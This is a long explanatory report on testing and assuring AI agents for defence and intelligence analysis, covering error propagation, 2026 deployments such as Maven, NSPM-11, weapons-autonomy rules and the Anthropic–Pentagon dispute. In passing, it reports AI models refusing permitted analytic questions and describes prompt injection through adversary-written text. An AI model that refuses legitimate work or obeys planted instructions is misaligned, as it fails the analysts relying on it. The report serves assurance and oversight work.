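# Testing and assuring AI agents in defence and intelligence while keeping human analytic skill

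## What AI agents do in defence and intelligence, and what it means to assure them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as search, databases or code. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want agents because much of their own work also takes several steps. To answer a question, staff search archives, compare reports, query databases and write up what they find. Assurance means giving decision-makers confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what they need within stated limits. This is harder for an agent than for most earlier military software, partly because the agent chooses its own steps and partly because the model, tools and data it relies on keep changing.

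### How an agent differs from a classifier and a chatbot

A single-purpose classifier takes one input and returns one label. For example, it can mark the vehicles in a frame of drone video. In its simplest form it keeps nothing from one frame to the next, and a tester can score it by comparing its labels with a person's. A chatbot can write about almost any subject, but it only produces text, and the user decides what to do with it.

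An agent puts the same kind of language model inside a loop. Software gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance a search with particular terms. The software runs the search, adds the results to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. The agent's plan is often just text in the record, and the model can revise the plan as results arrive. The agent's memory is whatever the software carries forward, such as the record, working notes and sometimes files that outlast the session.

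This matters for testing because each action determines what the model reads next. An agent that searches for the wrong thing may spend the rest of the run reading the wrong material, whereas a classifier that mislabels one frame still gets the same next frame. Some tools also have effects outside the record, such as changing a shared database or requesting new satellite images, so the next user starts from whatever the agent left behind.

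### Where an error enters and how it spreads

The example agent is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. It searches intelligence reports, queries databases and drafts an assessment for an analyst to review. Suppose the analyst asks whether a foreign army's 4th Brigade will move to the border within 30 days.

| Step | What the agent does | One way it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Splits the question into orders, readiness and transport | Considers rail only, so no later step looks at roads |
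| Search | Finds 140 reports and reads the top 20 | Uses the brigade's old name and misses everything written since the army renamed it |
| Notes | Condenses each report to a sentence or two | Drops the caveat that a source heard the claim second-hand, or counts one source twice |
| Database | Writes a query for rail movements | Swaps day and month and gets an empty result |
| Judgement | Chooses a likelihood | Treats the empty result as evidence that no trains moved |
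| Draft | Writes the assessment with citations | Puts a weak judgement into fluent, confident prose |

In the database slip, the query is valid, so the software reports no error and the agent writes "no rail movement" in its notes. It had planned to look for images of the railway yard only if trains had moved, so it skips them, and the one source that could have contradicted the note never enters the record. The draft then describes a move as very unlikely and cites the rail database. An analyst who follows the citation finds that the database is real and that the query did return nothing. Catching the fault takes someone who knows that zero trains in a month is odd for that line.

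An adversary can also cause errors deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI system reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. An agent that searches foreign-language news or captured documents is exposed to this because it reads a lot of text that outsiders wrote.

Testing the steps one at a time is a poor guide to how often a whole run succeeds. If each of the six steps came out right 97% of the time, and faults were independent and never repaired, about 83% of runs (0.97⁶) would be free of errors. Neither assumption is safe. The true rate could be higher, because an agent sometimes notices an odd result and tries again, or lower, because the 97% came from tests on clean inputs and a step that starts from a bad note will probably do worse. Testers therefore have to score whole runs as well as single steps, and keep the full record of each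 run so that they can find where a bad one went wrong.

### What is in use in 2026

The best-documented military case is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that fuses intelligence feeds for commanders and speeds up targeting. US forces used it in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign of strikes on Iran that began in early 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes Captain Timothy Hawkins, a US Central Command spokesman, who said that AI tools did the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He declined to name the tools or their makers. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports figures that two senior US Department of Defense officials gave at a conference in September. They said Maven had grown from about 50,000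 users in January to more than 100,000, and had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Unnamed sources say that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven during the campaign. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the process said that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. The department did not immediately respond to the Post, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Manson's sources, also unnamed, said Claude was one of the language models installed on the platform. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian's report that the platform also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for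 a strike.

In June the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited a different model. He said in a sworn statement that Maven's "frontier workflows" had let US forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and attributed the gain in efficiency to a government version of xAI's Grok (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). Several models can run on Maven, so both accounts may be true. But Stanley made the statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, so he had reason to stress Grok, and neither account shows how the work was divided between the models.

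The target counts need similar care because accounts differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in their commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anews, citing the Post, reports that the system proposed hundreds of targets and US forces struck 1,000. The system did not necessarily propose every target that was struck, and none of these numbers measures whether the targets were the right ones. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

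It is also unclear whether Maven contained an agent. A ranked list of coordinates could come from a model that chooses its own next step or from a fixed sequence designed by engineers. The department's plans suggest that fuller agents were still to come. Its January 2026 AI strategy created seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, aims to embed AI agents in command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations across the projects and had made no statement about their status by mid-August.

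GenAI.mil, another of the seven, gives far more people much more limited tools. The department announced it in December 2025 as a portal to commercial language models for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and a version of Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The department described the core features of ChatGPT on the portal as chat, files, projects and custom assistants. In September a senior official said more than 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These accounts mostly describe a text assistant.

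The portal hosts what the department calls agents. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026) describes a tool that lets staff who cannot program build helpers for multi-step tasks, such as summarising action items or drafting award submissions. In mid-2026 Stanley counted more than 100,000 of them, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Williams's *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* reports about 25,000 sessions a day, all on unclassified networks, which implies that most of these agents go unused on an average day. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, claims more than half a million agents, but that is a vendor's figure. None of the counts separates agents that plan and call tools from those that are little more than a saved prompt with some files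 attached.

Among intelligence agencies, the CIA has spoken most plainly about its use of AI. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he describes planned "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software that would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that AI produced the report with no human involvement. Ellis does not go that far in the remarks Defense One reports, and neither article says what the report was about or who checked it. The example agent falls between the CIA's planned coworkers and its later teams of agents because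 it chooses its own searches but a person reviews every draft.

### Testing, assurance and approval

Testing measures how an agent performs, and evaluation judges what the results imply for its intended use, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose testers run the example agent on 400 past questions whose answers the agency now knows, and senior analysts judge 352 of the drafts, or 88%, fit to send on after light editing. That score might be good enough for background papers that analysts have weeks to check, but much too low for warning of an attack. Test and evaluation comes in two broad kinds. Developmental testing aims to find and fix faults while engineers are still designing the system. Operational testing puts the system in front of real users in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for the mission.

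As well as tests, assurance needs to cover who can change the agent's permissions, what the supplier discloses about updates, how often reviewers catch planted errors, and what the office does when the agent is down. An assurance case sets this out in a written argument, for a stated use and setting, that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it.

Approval to field is a named official's decision. For the example agent, the official might allow it to write background papers on two regions for six months, with read-only access to the databases. The operating limits are the tasks, data, tools, permissions and conditions that the testers covered and the official approved. An official can approve a system on little evidence because a war is on, or refuse one with excellent results because the remaining risk is too high, so approval is weak evidence of quality.

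Security clearances can cause the same confusion. Vincent reports that all three model families on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5. This standard concerns whether a hosting environment may store and process sensitive unclassified data, so a model can meet it and still give wrong answers. Edwards reports that the department is also piloting AI agents to automate parts of the paperwork for an authority to operate, the permission that software needs before it runs on government networks. The agents may save a good deal of writing, but anyone who relies on the documents needs some assurance about the agent that drafted them.

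### Why one test before fielding is not enough

Kane and Chaudhry contrast the narrow systems that the department has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models that do many tasks and change constantly. They conclude that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works. Events in 2026 support them. Hours before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. By June the department was crediting Maven's results to Grok. GenAI.mil went from offering one supplier's models to offering three suppliers' models in under nine months. The January strategy also calls for the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release.

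Changing an agent's model can make it worse at some tasks even when the new model scores better overall. Suppose 50 of the example agent's 400 test questions involve reports that contradict one another. The old model produces acceptable drafts for 352 of the 400 questions (88%), including 45 of those 50 (90%). The new model produces acceptable drafts for 364 of the 400 (91%), but only 37 of the 50 (74%). A team that looked only at the overall score would field the new model and make the agent worse at the cases where analysts most need help. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which frontier models gave made-up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual queries. Those models are no longer the newest, and an agent that can search should do better than a model working from memory, but the range is wide enough to justify distrusting a test result carried over from another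 model or task.

An agency that controls its own copy of a model can freeze it, refusing updates until it has tested them. This helps, but the agency forgoes improvements and security fixes in the meantime, and the data and systems the model works with still change. An engineer may change how the archive ranks search results, so that the top 20 reports are different, or a database team may rename a column. The foreign army may rename its brigade, or learn what the agent looks for and stop doing it. Any of these changes can make last year's test score irrelevant. Staff who build their own agents add another source of change, and no central team could test 100,000 agents one by one. Assurance for those agents has to rest largely on limits that the platform enforces, such as which data an agent can read and whether it can send anything.

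The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum did not name an office to do the work or direct money to that work.

### Analytic tradecraft and the people who review

Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or look at its missiles themselves, so they rely on a service to collect and interpret information for them. An AI agent adds a second delegation, from the analyst to the machine. The minister or commander has little means of checking either, so the burden of checking falls on the analyst.

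Analytic tradecraft is the set of methods and standards analysts use to weigh sources, test hypotheses and state uncertainty. The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) maintains. It dates from 2007, and the director reapproved it in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, later amended), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Every product must also meet nine tradecraft standards. Four require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and assess alternative hypotheses. The other five cover relevance to the customer, clear argument, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and the use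 of visuals.

Writers choose likelihood terms from a fixed scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because likelihood refers to the event and confidence to the basis for the judgement.

A language model can easily follow rules like these. The example agent's draft on the 4th Brigade leads with its main message, uses "very unlikely" correctly and has a paragraph on alternatives. It still fails the standards that matter most, because its judgement rests on a query that returned no results and the agent never looked at the available images. A reviewer can't see this from the text alone, and has to go back to the sources and redo part of the analysis. A second AI tool that compares the draft with the tradecraft standards may catch a missing caveat, but if it runs on the same model and reads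 only the draft, it is likely to miss the same problems.

Officials who defend the use of AI in targeting and analysis rely heavily on this human check. Hawkins spoke of verification by human analysts, and Ellis said the CIA's coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". How well the check works depends on the reviewer's skill. Knowing that the brigade changed its name, or that a quiet month on that railway is suspicious, comes from years of running such searches by hand, and a reviewer without that knowledge has no basis for questioning the draft. Even a reviewer who has it can succumb to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

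Experienced analysts may get worse at work they no longer do (skill loss), and newcomers who have only ever edited an agent's drafts may never learn to do that work. Directive 203 offers partial protection, since it obliges agencies to train analysts in the standards every year and to review their analytic products regularly. But those reviews grade the products, so an agency whose agent improves each year could receive rising scores while its analysts lose the ability to write an assessment unaided or to see what is wrong with one.

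## The rules a system must meet and who approves it

A US team building the example agent must first comply with NSPM-11, a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The next level of rules consists of the defence department's own directives and the requirements that Congress writes into the annual defence authorisation act. Finally, an official must approve the agent for use. Many of these rules are changing because NSPM-11 ordered agencies to rewrite them. In the United Kingdom, a single directive, JSP 936, covers most of the same subjects.

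### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets AI policy for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It has four pillars. Adoption means giving staff the newest commercial models without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source systems from a range of suppliers to the mission, and building in-house where a commercial product won't do. Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. Accountability rules out censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and leaves commanders and agency heads answerable for how their people use AI.

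The assurance pillar matters most to a test team. The memorandum defines the pillar's four terms, which would translate roughly into the following evidence about the example agent.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Possible evidence for the example agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Share of acceptable drafts on the kinds of question its approval covers |
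| Robustness | The system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | The same share when reports are badly translated or use a unit's old name |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Whether an instruction to look for contrary evidence changes the agent's searches as well as its wording |
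| Controllability | People can monitor the system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action | How long a supervisor takes to notice and stop a run that has gone wrong |

None of the definitions includes a threshold. If the agent produces acceptable drafts for 88% of ordinary questions and 60% of those with badly translated reports, the memorandum gives no way to tell whether the agent is robust. The programme has to choose a threshold and justify it for the intended use.

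Steerability is difficult for an agency that buys its model, because the definition refers to internal behaviour, much of which the supplier fixes in training. The agency can change the instructions and tools around the model, and sometimes train it further, but it usually can't redo the original training.

Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of a system the military depends on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a supplier to switch off a model, but a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can still do so. To meet the requirement literally, a programme needs its own copy of the model on government-controlled servers and staff to accept or refuse each update.

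As far as the law allows, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, and this extends to subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for test and evaluation arrangements, and agency heads must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. A supplier's dispute with the government could now interrupt the example agent's service, so the team behind it should know how long it would take to put another model through the same tests.

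NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. Biden's memorandum came with a governance framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessment, testing and human oversight for others. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

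Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, see less of a break, but in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* they differ on what the memorandum is for. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks it is about managing the government's dependence on models it did not design and cannot replicate. The government uses contracts, several rival suppliers and its own testing to gain some control. He contrasts this with the Biden approach, which sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, finds more continuity than change. Both presidents' memoranda keep humans responsible and accountable, and he says an update to the weapons directive was coming anyway. He worries about whether this administration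 will follow its own words about accountability and the rule of law.

The assurance standard consists of four definitions and sets no thresholds, so Nguyen seems to overstate its precision when he calls it precise. But he also writes that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it". The memorandum ordered agencies to produce those means within 90 or 120 days.

### What was due by October 2026

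| Task | Responsible | Due | What the deadline required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Defence secretary | 3 September | Issue the update, then review it every year |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September | Issue the policy, with implementation and reporting requirements |
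| Standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation | Defence secretary (through the NSA director) and the director of national intelligence | 3 October | Submit the methods for White House review |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of national intelligence, defence secretary and NSA director | 3 October | Submit the strategy for White House review |

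The department appears to have missed the first deadline. Officials were still revising the directive after UN talks on autonomous weapons in September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of Washington Post reporting. No reissued directive was public by December 2026, so programmes still have to work from the 2023 text.

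The other three deadlines are harder to check from outside. The test methods and the risk strategy only had to reach White House officials by 3 October, for review before publication, and parts of the test methods may be classified. The governance policy had to be issued, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it. The policy should follow the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which governs AI elsewhere in the federal government, as closely as is appropriate, so M-25-21 is a reasonable guide for a team that has not seen the policy. A search for these documents may need to include "super intelligence" as well as "AI", because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to adopt the new term. Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reports that the Navy's version does not change existing contracts or statutory definitions.

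NSPM-11 also called for a curriculum by 3 October to teach national security staff how to use AI systems and what those systems can and cannot do. The memorandum does not require anyone to check whether staff can still do the work without AI.

### Weapon systems, and agents that only advise

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must go through realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt.

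Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon goes through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review, but the testing duties still apply to them.

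The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover the example agent, which applies no force. The agent's developers do not need those officials' signatures, and replacing its model does not trigger a new review under the directive, no matter how much the drafts change. The department's other rules still apply, including 5000.101, its operational test manual for AI-enabled systems.

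An agent that recommends targets is a harder case. Suppose a version of the example agent reads imagery reports and proposes railway bridges to strike. If an officer studies the proposals, chooses a bridge and enters it into a separate weapon system, the department can call the agent planning software. If the agent sends coordinates straight to the weapon and the officer only confirms them, the agent looks like part of the weapon. The combined system might still count as semi-autonomous, because under the directive's definition such weapons can cue and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects which to strike. Either way, the agent could avoid the senior review while greatly influencing what gets struck.

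*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions and notes that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the department to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire that results from targeting recommendations as well as from weapons themselves. Outsiders find it hard to judge how the department draws the line today. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

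The directive contains no detailed protocol for testing AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. But it does require realistic testing of any AI inside a weapon, and it makes the chief digital and AI officer responsible for guidance on how to do it.

According to Adevărul, the United States and Russia pressed for changes in the UN talks that removed several provisions from a draft text, including one requiring a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. This is weak evidence about the new directive, because a government may resist a binding international rule and still keep a similar rule for its own forces.

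### What Congress requires, and who approves an analytic agent

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 fills part of the gap for systems that are not weapons. Section 1533 requires the defence secretary to set up a cross-functional team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework, which is to include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the framework covers models the department already uses and will come with guidelines for buying future models. A team that fields the example agent before mid-2027 should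 therefore keep its test data in a form that can be used to reassess the agent once the new standards are written.

Section 1512 of the act required a security and governance policy for all the department's AI systems within 180 days. Legis1 lists the risks the policy must address, including data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, AI systems linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or AI from companies linked to those countries. It allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. The ban limits teams that want to run a freely downloadable model on their own servers, because some of the strongest are Chinese. Section 1534 provides for isolated environments in which staff can experiment with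 AI. The act also created a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 (Harper, 2025, writing before the bill passed).

The decision to approve an agent that drafts assessments usually falls to officials inside the agency, who can have wide discretion. For example, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised directive at the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence elements. The directive allows the chief AI officer and designated component and intelligence officials to approve uses of AI. The chief AI officer can also waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy and the reasons are documented.

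That directive requires human oversight when a use of AI is "high impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for instance, civil rights, safety or strategic assets. Under such a rule, the example agent might need no formal oversight when it writes a background paper on a foreign railway, but would need it if officials relied mainly on its draft to decide whom to put under surveillance. An approval that names the software but not the decisions its output will inform is therefore not enough to determine which duties apply.

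Rules also cover how engineers build the agent. A defence department instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats any code written by AI as unverified until it has passed review and security testing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. This record should help them work out what changed if an agent starts to behave differently.

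### The United Kingdom and other allies

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This directive applies across UK defence and covers every kind of AI from planning to retirement, so it would cover the example agent whether or not anyone considered it a weapon.

The directive puts into practice five principles from the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Human-centricity requires a team to assess the system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. Responsibility means that named humans answer for outcomes and have defined means of control. Understanding requires that the people who work with the system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. The other two principles require the team to look for and reduce unintended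 bias and harm, and to demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

To meet the duty of understanding for the example agent, the designers would have to show reviewers each search and its result, and the trainers would have to teach them what a suspicious result looks like. A user manual alone would not enable a reviewer to catch a fault like the empty rail query behind the 4th Brigade draft.

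Teams assess a project's ethical risks and revisit the assessment as the project develops. The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must approve the project, up to ministers. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the directive. An agent that writes background papers for several analysts to check would probably rate low, and one that proposes targets much higher, even if both used the same model. Matching scrutiny to risk suits analytic agents better than the American line between weapons and everything else. But it relies heavily on the first risk rating, which comes from a team with an interest in a low one, so a senior officer who accepts ratings unchallenged is a weak safeguard.

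NATO, the European Defence Agency and Australia offer principles and methods more than approvals. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Each member still approves its own systems. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025, but the agency does not license national systems. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 technical report by Australian defence researchers and colleagues, provides a checklist, a risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a legal and ethical assurance plan. The report did not set official policy, but programmes elsewhere could still use its tools.

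### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

All these rules assume that the government decides what a lawful system may do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the defence department adopted a policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. This let the department exclude Anthropic's products from its contractors' work as well as its own.

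The department's case rests on the argument that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. It told the court that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

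*"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reproduces remarks that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made on CNBC on 20 November. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications". He said a supplier with such terms is a risk to the department's supply chain, which consists largely of weapons developers. His description goes well beyond the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute. A ban on battlefield management would rule out much of what Maven does, and the department had used Claude to support operations in Iran.

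Anthropic denied that it was a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) summarises its arguments that the statute requires malicious intent, which Hegseth did not find, that immediate exclusion was not the only reasonable option, and that the decision violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. The company also argues that the precedent reaches far beyond AI. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that US companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

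In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, as unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

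The rulings can coexist because the statutes define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary", whereas the second covers "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought the second statute also required it. The majority accepted that the department had skipped mandatory procedures before excluding Anthropic, but held that the error was harmless.

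The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Mondaq, the majority still held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no later access to the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates and on refusals that the company had since resolved. An agency with its own copy of the model can refuse updates, but the copy still behaves as Anthropic trained it to. Changing supplier may not help, because other developers also train models to refuse some requests.

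Test teams should therefore count refusals separately from poor drafts. Suppose the example agent declines 8 of its 400 test questions (2%), and all 8 are among the 20 about chemical weapons. The agent then refuses 40% of the questions in that category, so an office that follows weapons proliferation could not rely on it, even though the overall rate looks tolerable.

For now the exclusion under the second statute stands, while a permanent injunction blocks the first designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. Mondaq notes that contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power"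 over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

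### Who sets the limits

The courts have considered whether the government may exclude a supplier that insists on limits. Even a final ruling on that question would leave open whether a language model should control a weapon or help to monitor a population. Nguyen names four bodies that could set such limits: the AI company, the executive branch through its own reading of what is lawful, the courts, and Congress.

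Each of the first three is open to a reasonable objection. Nobody elected the company, and it can rewrite its terms when its interests change. The executive would judge its own conduct, often in secret. Courts mostly act after the event and only on the dispute in front of them. Nguyen concludes that the authority belongs with Congress, and wants it to write into law the revised weapons rules, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and funding for independent evaluation. Horowitz looks to Congress too, but mainly as a check on an administration he does not trust to restrain itself. He also asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

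The Institute for Law & AI reports that Congress's drafts of the next defence authorisation act include provisions on autonomous weapons policy and AI procurement. Until a law settles these matters, programmes should record the source of each restriction in an agent's operating limits: statute, department policy, the approving official or the supplier's terms. Any of the four can change without the others, and programme staff may learn of a change in the supplier's terms only when they meet a refusal they have not seen before.

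## Writing the assurance case

The assurance case is the written argument that the agent works within the restrictions the programme has gathered from statute, policy, officials and suppliers. An approving official should be able to start from a claim such as "this agent is fit to draft background papers on two regions", follow the reasoning down to the test records, and find any point where the reasoning fails.

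### How to build a case

Most cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a record, such as a test result, an inspection report or a log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose a team claims that the example agent cites real sources and attaches a spreadsheet of 400 test runs. The spreadsheet supports the claim only if the 400 questions resemble the ones analysts will ask and whoever scored the runs opened the citations, so the team has to argue both points.

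Safety engineers often draw the structure as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A tidy chart can still contain poor reasoning. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that such notations leave the logic of the claims and the scope of the evidence to the analyst.

The team starts by stating the agent's use and operating limits. The example agent will write background papers on two regions for six months, using a named version of the model and read-only database access, and an analyst will review every draft. JSP 936, from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), requires teams to define the approved operating conditions clearly, then test across those conditions, at their boundaries and with inputs from outside them. A team that specifies "two regions" must therefore test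 what the agent does when an analyst asks about a third.

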